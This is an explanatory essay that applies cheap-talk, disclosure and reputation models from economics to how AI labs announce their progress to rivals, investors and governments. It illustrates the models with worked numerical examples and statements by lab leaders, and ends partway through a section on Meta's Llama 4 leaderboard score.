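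In the most informative equilibrium, senders tell the truth when *d* is 0.5. At 1.2 they reveal only whether the number is low (1 or 3) or high (5, 7 or 9). At 2 they reveal only whether it is 1, and at 4 they reveal nothing. Cai and Wang used two correlations to measure what happened, where 1 means two quantities move together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| *d* | Rounds of play | Number and message, predicted | Number and message, actual | Number and action, predicted | Number and action, actual |
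|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 70 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 390 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 580 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.21 |

Communication got worse as the bias grew, as Crawford and Sobel's theory implies. But whenever the equilibrium called for senders to hold something back, they revealed more than it predicted. Receivers didn't use all of this extra information. Their actions followed the true number more closely than predicted only at *d* = 4.

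The messages at *d* = 4 show how senders revealed information. When receivers saw a 5, the true number averaged 3.25, and 44% of the time it was 1. Senders with a 1 wanted receivers to choose 5, and many sent that number. Some subjects always told the truth, and some receivers always believed the message or just subtracted 4. Cai and Wang could sort about three quarters of the subjects into such types, each reasoning at most a few steps ahead. They found no clear sign of learning in a session of 31 rounds.

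Even when messages contain information, a receiver who takes them too literally can do worse than one who ignores them. At *d* = 4, receivers averaged 65.8 points, but they would have averaged about 71.6 by ignoring the sender and choosing 5 every time. Senders averaged 36.9, compared with the 29.5 they would have earned from babbling.

It is hard to know how much of this applies to AI labs. Competitors have far more at stake than students playing for about $10 to $32, and they employ people to read each other's announcements. That should make them less gullible, but it may also make the senders more careful.

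### Coarse meaning is different from vague wording

Alpha's three claims are coarse because each covers many levels of progress, not because of their wording. Dean points out that Alpha could use the names of football teams instead, as long as Beta knew which team stood for which range. "Good progress" is as informative as "between 0.13 and 0.47" if labs use the phrase only for progress in that range.

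Precise wording can also convey only coarse information. If every lab above 0.47 would announce that its internal model is "ten times better", Beta learns from Alpha's announcement only that Alpha is above 0.47. A vague phrase such as "a major step forward" conveys no information if labs use it regardless of their progress.

Real announcements use ordinary language, which could affect how much they reveal. In *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, Minozzi and Woon (2025) suspected that Cai and Wang's result arose partly because people had to send numbers. A sender who must pick a number can't easily say "somewhere in the upper half". Minozzi and Woon recruited 74 people in Pittsburgh to play a similar game with a target between −100 and 100. Some senders chose a number on a slider, and others typed whatever they liked. In half the rounds, senders wanted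 the response to be 40 above the target, which is a bias of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other half, they wanted it to be 80 above, which should have led to babbling.

Minozzi and Woon found that typed messages revealed more than numbers did, although they had expected free text to bring people closer to the equilibrium. The correlation between target and response was 0.64 with text and 0.47 with numbers, and the average error was 39 points with text and 44 with numbers. A receiver who ignored every message and always chose 0 would have been off by about 50 points. Senders got most of the benefit of text, especially when the bias was large.

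Minozzi and Woon also note that experiments generally give little or no support to the idea that people divide the scale into ranges. Senders tend to report a value somewhat above the true one. The prediction that messages carry less information as interests diverge is therefore better supported than the exact boundaries between ranges. If lab leaders behave like these senders, a rival could work out how much each speaker usually adds and learn more from a boast than the model predicts.

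### Claims that rank a lab's own abilities

So far Alpha's progress has been a single number, but a lab has many abilities. In *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010) showed that a sender with several things to report can be informative even if it always wants to impress, however biased it is.

Suppose Beta wants to know how far Alpha has got in coding and in robotics. The two are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Alpha wants the sum of Beta's two estimates to be as high as possible. The claim "We are ahead in both" carries no information, because Alpha would make it whether or not it was true. But Alpha can credibly say which of the two it is better at. If it names coding, Beta's estimates become 2/3 for coding and 1/3 for robotics, and if it names robotics they are the other way round. Naming one ability lowers Beta's estimate of the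 other, so the sum is 1 either way and Alpha has no reason to lie. Beta's remaining variance for each ability falls from 0.083 to 0.056.

This still works if Alpha cares more about one ability. If Alpha cares four times as much about Beta's estimate of its coding as about Beta's estimate of its robotics, Beta expects Alpha to be quick to boast about coding, so it discounts that boast. In equilibrium, Alpha names robotics whenever its robotics score is above about 0.32 plus 0.36 times its coding score.

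| What Alpha names as its strength | Beta's estimate of coding | Beta's estimate of robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Robotics | 0.44 | 0.74 |

Naming coding barely raises Beta's estimate of Alpha's coding and lowers its estimate of Alpha's robotics a good deal. Naming robotics, the less valuable claim, has a large effect. With coding weighted four times as heavily as robotics, both rows give Alpha the same total of 2.5. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that such a balance always exists when there are at least two abilities, whatever weights the sender gives them.

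A sender can benefit this way. In one of their examples, a seller has two products and a customer who will buy at most one. Without any advice, the chance of a sale is 1/2. If the seller says which product is better, the chance rises to 2/3, and the customer also makes a better choice. The seller gains because it needs only one attractive product. A lab hoping to win a customer with one outstanding skill is in a similar position. But a lab does better to keep quiet than to rank its abilities if a visible weakness would hurt it more than a visible strength would help it.

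Beta learns from a ranking whether Alpha is better at coding or robotics, but its estimate of Alpha's total capability, which may be what a rival most wants to know, stays at 1. The ranking can help Beta decide which field to compete in, but it is little help in deciding how hard to race overall.

The result also depends on Beta knowing how Alpha weighs its abilities. If Alpha is secretly about to raise money for a coding product, it will name coding regardless of the truth. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that communication survives if such hidden motives are unlikely enough. Wolitzky raises the more basic doubt that, because Alpha gets the same payoff from either claim, any slight private preference could decide which one it makes, regardless of which is true. It is an open question whether these equilibria are robust to such preferences.

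### Three statements by lab leaders

When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, Sam Altman warned that it would not crush benchmarks but called it a different kind of intelligence. He was ranking the model's strengths, placing conversation above test scores, where OpenAI's reasoning models were stronger. Conceding that weakness made his praise more believable than praise alone would have been. Rivals learned from his statement where OpenAI thought the model was strong, but little about how far OpenAI had got overall. They could soon check the claim by trying the model themselves.

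Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in a July 2025 essay, *Personal Superintelligence*, that the company had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, though slowly for now. If Meta had a small upward bias, this claim would belong with "good progress" in the example, and rivals should have lowered their estimates, because a lab with fast self-improvement would hardly call it slow. But Meta was hiring researchers aggressively that summer and had good reason to look like a leader. If its bias was large, it might have claimed glimpses even with nothing to show. The word "slow" is more credible than the claim of glimpses because it didn't help Meta impress anyone.

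In October 2026, Demis Hassabis forecast that artificial general intelligence was two to three years away. The forecast contains numbers but may still be coarse, because labs at very different stages could make it and it concerns the whole field as much as Google DeepMind. The best evidence that it isn't babbling is that his forecasts have changed. In March 2025 he said five to ten years, so the forecast has shortened by more than the time that has passed. Listeners couldn't make that comparison if he always said "soon". Even so, every lab released better models in those 19 months, and Hassabis could have revised his forecast on public evidence alone.

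## Announcements heard by rivals, investors and governments at once

Rivals, investors, customers, employees and officials all heard the statements by Altman, Zuckerberg and Hassabis, and a lab may want each group to draw a different conclusion. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) showed that adding a second audience can make a claim credible when the first audience would not have believed it alone, but can also undermine a claim that the first audience would have believed.

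### One message for two audiences

Suppose Alpha is either ahead of Beta or behind it, and only Alpha knows which. Investors want to fund Alpha generously if it is ahead and cautiously if it is behind. Beta wants to race hard if Alpha is ahead and ease off if Alpha is behind. Each audience cares only about getting its own decision right, and Alpha's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs from their two decisions.

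What matters is how much Alpha gains when an audience believes the truth instead of the opposite. Let this gain be *v*₁ with investors when Alpha is ahead and *v*₂ when it is behind, and let *w*₁ and *w*₂ be the same gains with Beta. A negative number means that Alpha would rather mislead. If Alpha talks to investors alone, it can be credible only if neither *v*₁ nor *v*₂ is negative, and the same goes for Beta. A public statement reaches both audiences, so the condition for honesty becomes

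*v*₁ + *w*₁ ≥ 0 and *v*₂ + *w*₂ ≥ 0.

Suppose Alpha wants money from investors and wants its rival Beta to race less hard. Telling investors the truth is worth 3 to Alpha when it is ahead and −1 when it is behind. Telling Beta the truth is worth −1 when Alpha is ahead and 2 when it is behind. In private, Alpha would tell investors it was ahead even when it was behind, and would tell Beta it was behind even when it was ahead, so neither audience should believe it. In public, if Alpha is behind, boasting would gain it 1 from investors but lose it 2 because Beta would race harder. If Alpha is ahead, playing down its progress would gain it 1 from Beta but lose it 3 in funding. Honesty is better by 2 when Alpha is ahead and by 1 when it is behind, so Alpha tells the truth either way. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

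If Alpha wants to deter Beta, falsely claiming to be ahead helps it with both audiences. Suppose that telling Beta the truth gains Alpha 1 when it is ahead and −2 when it is behind. Adding the gains from the other audience brings the totals to 4 and −3. A lab that is behind will therefore claim to be ahead, so nobody can rely on that claim.

In Farrell and Gibbons's example, a firm could talk credibly to the capital market in private, but would always tell a possible competitor whatever discouraged it from entering. If the firm cares more about the capital market, it stays honest in public and the competitor can learn from what it says (one-sided discipline). If the firm cares more about keeping the competitor out, the competitor's presence ruins the firm's credibility with investors too (subversion).

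| Gains with investors (ahead, behind) | Gains with Beta (ahead, behind) | Sums | Where Alpha can be credible | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, −1 | −1, 2 | 2, 1 | Only in public | Mutual discipline |
| 3, −1 | 1, −2 | 4, −3 | Nowhere | No communication |
| 3, 1 | 1, −0.5 | 4, 0.5 | In public, and in private with investors | One-sided discipline |
| 3, 1 | 1, −2 | 4, −1 | Only in private with investors | Subversion |

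Mutual discipline requires more than two audiences that reward opposite lies. The relative value of the two rewards must also depend on whether the lab is ahead or behind. In the example, funding is worth 3 to a lab that is ahead and only 1 to a lab that is behind, while a relaxed rival is worth more to the lab that is behind. If funding were worth 3 and a relaxed rival 1 to both labs, the sums would be 2 and −2, and a lab that was behind would boast. Extra money may well be worth more to a lab that already has a working method to spend it on, but this is an assumption about labs, not a result of the model.

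Even a lab that could be honest in public may prefer to say nothing. Suppose that, without any news, investors would fund Alpha generously and Beta would ease off. In the mutual discipline example, silence is then worth 3 to a lab that is ahead and 2 to one that is behind, compared with 2 and 1 for honesty. Farrell and Gibbons think a sender in this position might refuse to speak in public, though it might still make meaningless statements in private.

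*How to Talk to Multiple Audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2008) extended the analysis to a continuous scale like the one in Crawford and Sobel's model. If Alpha cares equally about both audiences, public talk works as if Alpha faced a single audience with the average of the two biases. Suppose Alpha wants investors to respond 0.40 too strongly and Beta to respond 0.30 too weakly. Each bias is too large for private talk to convey anything, but their average is 0.05, so in public Alpha can credibly make the same three claims as before, from "early days" to "breakthrough". If Alpha wanted Beta to respond 0.30 too strongly, the average would be 0.35 and public talk would convey nothing either.

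### How a competitor makes good news believable

*Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures* (Gigler, 1994) showed how such conflicting motives can arise from ordinary competition. In its model, a firm that knows how strong demand will be has to raise a fixed sum by selling shares, and then competes with a rival. If the firm announces strong demand and is believed, investors accept a smaller stake for their money, but the rival produces more.

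The market price is *t* − *q*₁ − *q*₂, where *t* is the strength of demand and *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the two firms' outputs. The rival produces a third of what it believes *t* to be. Before giving investors their share, an honest firm earns 100 if *t* is 30 and 144 if *t* is 36. If a firm with strong demand convinces both the rival and investors that demand is weak, the rival produces 10 instead of 12 and the firm's profit rises to 169. But to raise 40, the firm must sell 40% of its shares instead of 28%, which leaves its owners with 101 instead of the 104 they would get if the firm were honest.

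| Money to raise | Owners' payoff when demand is weak: truth, lie | Owners' payoff when demand is strong: truth, lie | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80, 70 | 124, 135 | Firms with strong demand understate it |
| 40 | 60, 58 | 104, 101 | Both tell the truth |
| 60 | 40, 47 | 84, 68 | Firms with weak demand overstate it |

Gigler allowed demand to take any value in a range, and Smith shows why the firm then cannot be fully honest and reveals only which of several intervals demand falls in. Private disclosure to either audience conveys nothing useful. The main lesson of Raghunandan's slides on the model, *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures (Gigler ’94)* (2015), is that the harm from informing a competitor can increase disclosure, whereas earlier models had treated that harm as a reason to keep quiet. *Disclosure-Disciplining Mechanisms*, a later article in the *Accounting Review*, found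 that greater harm from informing competitors can leave the disclosing firm better off, because investors believe it more.

Gigler's firm has good news about the whole market, which is also good news for its rival. A lab is in a similar position when it announces that a new training method works or that businesses will pay for AI agents. But if Alpha announces that it alone has a cheaper method, a rival in the same kind of competition would cut its output, so Alpha would gain from the reactions of both investors and the rival. Fear of informing a rival therefore does more to make claims about what is possible in AI credible than claims about who is winning.

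### Which way each audience pulls

Labs have more than two audiences, and Alpha's gains from all of them count toward the sums.

Labs have a reason to make stronger claims to attract recruits, since researchers would rather join a leader. Current employees are harder to fool because many of them use the internal models. Some also talk to reporters, so a lab that exaggerates risks having its own staff correct it. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the safety risks were. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt it, and said it had already delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

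Customers also reward boasts, at least about internal models they can't try. But if a lab praises its next model too highly, customers may put off buying the current one.

AI companies have a reason to claim less for their models if regulators restrict the most capable ones. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers after the US government ordered it to suspend access by foreign nationals, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. About two weeks later, the government let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, Tech Policy Press reported. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an administration official blamed the way Anthropic had responded to vulnerabilities in Fable 5, so the case is not clear evidence that boasting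 brings restrictions. Still, other labs now know that they can lose their foreign customers overnight because of a powerful model.

In *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019) found that firms in their model disclose more when threatened with stricter disclosure rules, but mostly just enough to avoid those rules.

A lab also has reason to claim less if a foreign government controls something it needs. Zhipu, the Beijing company that makes the GLM models, has been on the US Entity List since January 2025 and so can't buy Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*. If a Chinese lab seems close to the frontier, Washington has more reason to keep or tighten such limits. A lab's own government may give it reason to claim more, if that government prefers to support a national leader.

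Governments could restore the credibility that Alpha lost when it tried to deter Beta, but only if the effect of their restrictions fell within a narrow range. The sums in that example were 4 if Alpha was ahead and −3 if it was behind. Suppose a government would restrict any lab it believed to be ahead, and this would reduce the lab's payoff by 3.5. Both sums become 0.5, and Alpha is honest again. If the restriction reduced the payoff by only 2, a lab that was behind would still boast, and if the reduction were 5, a lab that was ahead would hide its progress.

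A lab can't always control which audience reacts to a statement. In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that its position on AI safety could bring political backlash (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, drew attention to the prospectus's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought it played the danger down considerably so that Anthropic would sound like a normal company. A prospectus isn't pure cheap talk, since investors can sue over false statements, but Anthropic's shows how hard it is to write one text for several audiences.

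### Zhipu's messages in January 2026

Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, and they closed up 13% that day. In a letter to employees, noted in Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*, its founder and chief scientist, Tang Jie, said the company aimed to become a global leader in large language models within the year, according to TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Targets Global Leadership in 2026* (2026). The letter was addressed to staff, but the press reported it on the day of the listing, so investors could read it too.

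Two days later, Tang spoke at a research summit in Beijing that Zhipu hosted with Tsinghua University. According to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, he said that China's gap with the United States "might still be widening", since most American models were closed and the success of China's open ones could mislead outsiders. By March, Zhipu was again stressing its strength, telling shareholders under its listed name, Knowledge Atlas, that it had consistently ranked first among the world's open-source developers and had secured a place in the "global top tier".

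These statements can all be true. A company can set a target for the year that it hasn't reached in January, and it can lead in open models while falling further behind closed ones. But Zhipu stressed leadership to employees and shareholders and the gap to researchers, which fits the incentives each audience creates. Admitting the gap may also have helped Zhipu with governments, since Washington has less reason to restrict a lab that is falling behind, and Beijing has more reason to help it. Figures from Alibaba and Tencent gave similar warnings and complained of a lack of resources, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026).

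Tang's warning is more credible than the target because investors who had just bought Zhipu's shares could hear it. They don't seem to have minded, since the shares reached new highs on 12 January, the first trading day after the summit, according to GMT8 Press' *Dual Large‑Model Leaders Propel Hong Kong Stocks Higher As AI Applications Diversify*. If Tang expected this reaction, the admission carried little risk for Zhipu and is weaker evidence than it seems.

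### Private briefings

Tang's warning was public, so Zhipu had to accept every audience's reaction to it. A lab that briefs one audience in private faces only that audience's reaction. In the mutual discipline example, investors and Beta can both trust a statement made publicly, but not the same statement made to them privately. So an investor who is told privately that a lab is far ahead should be more skeptical than if the lab had said so in front of rivals it wanted to make complacent.

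Private talk is better when a public audience would undermine it. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that heads of state might do nothing but posture if they had to negotiate entirely in public. A lab that warns a security agency about a dangerous ability may be in a similar position, if both want to prevent an attack and the lab would rather not admit the danger to customers.

The chance of a leak makes a private briefing more like a public one. Suppose Alpha briefs investors and Beta finds out what it said with probability *p*. If Alpha is behind, it gains 1 from investors by lying but expects to lose 2*p* from Beta's reaction, so it tells the truth if *p* is at least one half.

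A lab can also follow a public claim with private details. In one of Goltsman and Pavlov's examples, the sender wants exactly what one listener wants, but wants the other to respond a quarter of the scale less than that listener would choose. The listeners could be a government partner and Beta. Alpha publicly announces only whether its progress is above or below about 0.73, then privately gives the partner the exact figure only if it is above. Alpha's average loss is 0.129, compared with 0.135 from public talk alone and 0.146 from private talk alone. Alpha has to withhold the figure after a low claim, because otherwise a strong lab would claim to be weak in public and tell the partner the truth later.

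In January 2025, Sam Altman scheduled a closed-door briefing for US officials, according to Axios' *Coming soon* (2025). There were rumors that a leading company, possibly OpenAI, would soon announce AI agents able to do complex work at a PhD level. The day after the Axios story, Altman told the public that OpenAI had not built artificial general intelligence and that people should cut their expectations by "100x", as Fortune (2025) reported. Officials had grounds to take that denial seriously because investors and customers heard it too, and it gave them no reason to spend more. If OpenAI wanted government support whether or not its agents worked, the model predicts that officials would learn nothing from a private description of them.

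A demonstration would give officials evidence they can verify, and a government review before release could do the same. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (September 2026) described a voluntary review of this kind for OpenAI's Astra model.

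## How a record of past claims limits exaggeration

Labs make most claims without a government review, but listeners can often judge them later, when the lab releases the AI model or the forecast date passes. The theoretical models so far treat an announcement as a single event, but a lab that expects to make more announcements has a reason to be honest now, because its rivals, investors and customers will compare what it says today with what follows.

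### When honesty is worth more than a lie

Suppose Alpha gains 10 if it exaggerates and people believe it. There is a 0.6 chance that they find out before the next period. If they do, Alpha loses 4 in every later period, because people no longer believe its announcements even when they are true. Alpha values a payoff next period at 0.9 of the same payoff today, which is its discount factor. The later losses are therefore worth

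4 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 4 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 36

today, and the expected loss from lying is 0.6 × 36 = 21.6. That is more than 10, so Alpha tells the truth. It would do so whenever the chance of exposure was above about 28%.

Suppose the race has a 30% chance of ending each period, perhaps because one lab wins outright, and that Alpha's reputation has no value afterwards. Alpha multiplies each later loss by the chance that the race is still going, so its discount factor falls to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The expected loss from lying is 0.6 × 4 × 0.63/0.37, or about 4.1, so Alpha does better by lying. With these numbers, this is true whenever the chance of the race ending is above about 10% per period.

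Labs that expect powerful AI soon therefore have less reason to protect their records. If a period is six months and Alpha expects the race to last three years on average, the long end of Hassabis's forecast, the race has a one-in-six chance of ending each period. The expected loss from lying is then 7.2, still less than the gain of 10. Growth in the AI market gives labs more reason to be honest, because credibility may be worth more later. But if the chance of the race ending is 30% per period, the loss from damaged credibility would have to grow by about 35% per period for honesty to become the better choice again.

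A known end date would be worse still. Alpha would have no reason to be honest in the last period, so Beta would ignore its claims. Alpha would then have no credibility to protect in the period before, and so on back to the start. This argument assumes that Beta knows exactly what Alpha wants. If Beta is unsure, Alpha may be honest for a while even with a known end date.

### Building credibility and spending it

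Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a listener who must decide whether to trust a sender whose motives are uncertain. The sender may be a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, whose interests are opposed to the listener's. According to Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001), the enemy in this model sometimes tells the truth to build its reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

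Suppose Beta thinks Alpha is equally likely to be a friend or an enemy, and expects an enemy to tell the truth 60% of the time in the early rounds. If Alpha's first claim is true, the chance that Alpha is a friend rises, by Bayes' rule, to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), or about 63%. After a second true claim, it rises to 74%. A single lie reduces the chance to zero, because a friend never lies. An enemy therefore has the most to gain from a lie just after a run of true statements. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) note that such models typically begin with a period of building trust, followed by exploitation that destroys it.

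A company willing to lie will wait until it has enough to gain. In the earlier example, with no risk of the race ending, Alpha lost 21.6 on average by lying, so it would lie to gain 40 but not to gain 10. If Alpha has described a dozen ordinary product launches accurately, Beta has good reason to believe its claims about the next launch, but much less reason to believe its claims about a breakthrough that could decide the race.

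Honest labs also make mistakes, especially in forecasts. Bénabou and Laroque (1992) extended Sobel's model to senders with imperfect information, so that a false statement no longer proves bad intent. Suppose a friend's forecasts fail 20% of the time and an enemy's fail 60% of the time. One failure then lowers the chance that Alpha is a friend from 50% to 25%, and a subsequent success raises it to 40%. An enemy can therefore exploit its reputation several times before losing it.

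### Why stronger firms admit to weak products

Sobel assumes that the friend is honest. In the *Vaporware* model (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2005), every firm would lie if lying had no consequences, and some are honest only because they expect to have good products later.

A firm develops one product in each of two product cycles, and each product turns out good or poor. The firm's type is its chance of developing a good one, which is the same in both cycles. The firm knows its type, but customers don't. Each cycle has three steps:

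1. The firm learns whether its coming product is good or poor and announces one or the other.
2. Customers either buy an existing product from another supplier or wait. Those who buy can't switch later. Waiting costs some customers more than others, so more of them wait if they expect a better product.
3. The firm launches the product and everyone sees its quality.

The firm makes money from every customer who waits, even if the product is poor, so with only one cycle it would always say "good" and customers would ignore the claim. The same is true in the second of the two cycles, but customers' opinion of the firm's research ability still affects how many of them wait then.

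A good reputation is worth more to a strong firm, because each extra customer who waits is more profitable if the product is good, and a strong firm is more likely to have a good product. So when a first-cycle product turns out poor, a strong firm is more willing to lose customers now to keep its reputation. Choi and colleagues show that, if the second cycle matters enough, there is an equilibrium with a cutoff in firm strength. Firms with a good product always say so. Among firms with a poor product, those above the cutoff admit it, while those below claim the product is good and customers discover at launch that it isn't.

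To put numbers on this, suppose that all types from 0 to 1 are equally likely, that customers' waiting costs are evenly spread, and that a good product earns three times as much per customer as a poor one. With a discount factor of 0.9, a firm at the cutoff *c* is indifferent between lying and telling the truth when

1/(1 + 2*c* − *c*²) = 0.9 × (1 + 2*c*) × 2/(3(2 − *c*)).

The left side is the probability customers assign to the product being good when they hear "good", which measures the immediate gain from lying. On the right, 1 + 2*c* is the firm's average profit per customer in the second cycle, where the profit on a poor product is set to 1. The last fraction is the difference in reputation between a firm that admits its product is poor and one that customers catch lying. The solution is a cutoff of about 0.36.

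| What happened in the first cycle | Customers' estimate of the chance that the next product is good |
|---|---|
| Firm said "good" and the product was good | 0.67 |
| Firm said "poor" and the product was poor | 0.57 |
| Firm said "good" and the product was poor | 0.17 |

The estimate was 0.50 before the first cycle, so a firm that admits to a poor product ends up with a better reputation than it started with. Customers know that only firms above the cutoff make such admissions. The word "good" is also informative, but only moderately, raising the estimated chance of a good product from 0.50 to 0.63.

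A 30% chance that the race ends before the second cycle raises the cutoff from 0.36 to 0.51, and more firms lie. If firms value the second cycle at less than a quarter of the first, all those with poor products lie and announcements carry no information. If they value it at more than three times the first, all firms tell the truth.

In its antitrust case against IBM, the US Justice Department accused the company of announcing its System/360 computers prematurely in the 1960s to hurt competitors. Three economists who defended such announcements argued that deliberate lies were highly improbable because lying would tarnish a firm's reputation. In the model of Choi and colleagues, weak firms lie anyway because their reputation is worth less to them. Customers in the model are still better off on average than they would be under a government ban on announcements, because they discount what they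 hear and still learn something from it. Choi and colleagues caution that this may not hold when a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it, because announcements could then help an inferior technology win.

In the model, labs make claims to customers, but a rival can draw the same conclusions from those claims. It should be most suspicious of large claims from a lab that is unlikely to have a strong AI system in the next cycle. It should also remember that the model assumes a launch will expose the lie, and a lab may never launch the system it boasts about.

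### When a good reputation keeps an honest adviser quiet

A speaker who worries about its reputation may also hold back a claim that is true. In Morris's model, an adviser has imperfect information about which of two situations is real, and reports to a decision maker. The adviser may be a good one, who wants what the decision maker wants, or a biased one, who always wants the strongest possible response. The decision maker learns which situation was real after making the decision, and then the same adviser gives advice on a new question.

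Suppose a lab tells a government whether a new model would be dangerous in the hands of hackers. The model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and the lab's tests are right 90% of the time. Officials think there is a 50% chance that the lab is honest and a 50% chance that it would warn them regardless of the facts, perhaps because it sells security products. If an honest lab reports its test result, officials will update their view of the lab as follows.

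| What the lab said | What turned out to be true | Chance that the lab is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Dangerous | 47% |
| Dangerous | Safe | 9% |
| Safe | Either | 100% |

Even a correct warning slightly lowers the lab's reputation, because an alarmist would have given the same warning. Saying "safe" convinces officials that the lab is not alarmist, even if the claim turns out to be wrong. An honest lab cares about its reputation because it wants officials to listen next time. In the final round, officials who hear a warning believe danger is 90% likely if they know the lab is honest, but only 63% likely if they see a 50% chance that it is honest.

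To protect its reputation, an honest lab has a reason to say "safe" even when its tests indicate otherwise. Morris proves that if later decisions matter enough to a good adviser, no informative equilibrium exists in the first round, so the adviser's information is lost even though it wants only to help. But the prospect of future influence also makes a biased adviser lie less, and the decision maker may learn which kind of adviser it has. Any of these effects can be the largest. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, found that reputation can also have the opposite effect, leading unbiased experts to deliberately take the unpopular position.

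Rival labs share few interests, so Morris's result applies more to warnings to governments than to boasts to rivals. But a rival that hears a mild public statement still can't be sure that the lab has little to report, because the lab may only be trying not to sound like a company that exaggerates.

### What weakens the check

The later a lie is exposed, the less the liar loses. In the example with no risk of the race ending, honesty is still the better choice if exposure is delayed by seven periods, but not if it is delayed by eight. With a 10% chance of the race ending each period, a delay of one period is enough to make lying the better choice. It cuts the expected loss from lying from 10.2 to 8.3, which is less than the gain of 10.

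Outsiders can quickly test a released model, but they can't test one that a lab keeps internal. When Elon Musk launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, he said that it came close to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Two days later the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 published *Grok 4.5和Claude 4.8，在我电脑里“打”起来了*, a hands-on comparison of the two.

A lab can also choose words that nobody can prove wrong. When someone asked Musk in September 2026 how close Grok 4.8 was to artificial general intelligence, he replied that Grok 5 would reach it, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). People disagree about what artificial general intelligence is, so he could defend that claim after almost any launch. If loose wording brings the chance of exposure below 28%, the lab in the first example gains by lying, provided that people still believe the claim as readily. Careful listeners will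 believe a loosely worded claim less readily, so an honest lab has a reason to name a test and a date.

Staff turnover has a similar effect to the end of the race. If an executive has a 30% chance of leaving each period and stops caring about the lab's reputation after leaving, the expected loss from a lie is again 4.1, even though the lab will continue. The lab can limit this effect by having staff clear claims with people who expect to stay. Executives also have their own reputations, which follow them to their next jobs.

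A leaked claim may not go on the lab's record. The January 2025 rumors of PhD-level agents were anonymous, so nobody had to retract them when Altman told people to lower their expectations. In the first example, the lab gains by lying through a leak if its loss when the claim proves false is less than about 46% of the usual loss. This assumes that people believe leaks as readily as official statements. Some may believe leaks more, because they think the lab wanted to keep the information secret.

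Even a perfect record of past claims does little to discourage understatement. If Alpha says it has made little progress and never releases its best model, Beta has no evidence that Alpha understated its progress.

### Late software and its cost

Software companies have announced products early for decades, and many of those products arrive late. *Truth or Consequences* (Bayus, Jain and Rao, 2001) studied 123 important software products announced in advance between 1985 and 1995. *When Is a Preannounced New Product Likely to Be Delayed?* (Wu, Balasubramanian and Mahajan) reports that 47% of those 123 products were more than three months late.

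Most of this need not be deception, because software is hard to schedule and a company can miss a date it sincerely expected to meet. Wu and colleagues also cite a 1995 survey of 8,000 US software projects, in which 84% ran late, went over budget or lacked planned features. A missed date is therefore closer to the failed forecast in Bénabou and Laroque's model than to the lie in Sobel's.

The pattern of delays is more informative than the total. Bayus and colleagues found that larger firms were less likely to be over three months late. This fits the idea that firms with more future business protect their reputations more, but large firms may also just plan better, or be cautious for fear of antitrust action. Wu and colleagues expected longer delays when a firm announced a product to counter a competitor's move, since it may rush to announce before the design is settled. Using data from managers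 in the computer and telecommunications industries, they concluded that a firm's motives help to explain delays, as do its abilities and the pressure on it to deliver. A rival might therefore give less weight to a launch date that a lab announces the day after a competitor's release.

Investors punish delays. In *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm*, Hendricks and Singhal (1997) studied 101 firms that announced they would miss a promised launch date. The announcement reduced a firm's market value by 5.25% on average, or $119.3 million in 1991 dollars. The effect was negative at every stage of product development, and software and hardware firms were especially vulnerable, according to Georgia Tech, where Singhal worked.

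A share price reflects expected profits far into the future, so this fall corresponds to the 36 in the first example, the present value of a lasting loss. But lost credibility can explain only part of the fall. A late product also means lost sales and may give a competitor a permanent lead, and investors would mark the firm down for those even if it had never announced a date. The firms in the study also admitted to their delays, and a lab that quietly stops mentioning a model may lose less.

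Business partners can also punish a firm. Wu and colleagues note that when an operating system is late, companies writing programs for it may have to stretch their budgets for 6 to 18 months or abandon projects. If they are large enough and have other options, they can cooperate less next time or end the relationship. An AI lab whose customers build products around its next model faces a similar risk.

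### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025. In the announcement, Meta reported that one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena, a leaderboard on which people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. That score put it in second place. Meta disclosed in the announcement that the score came from an experimental chat version, but the version people could download was different.

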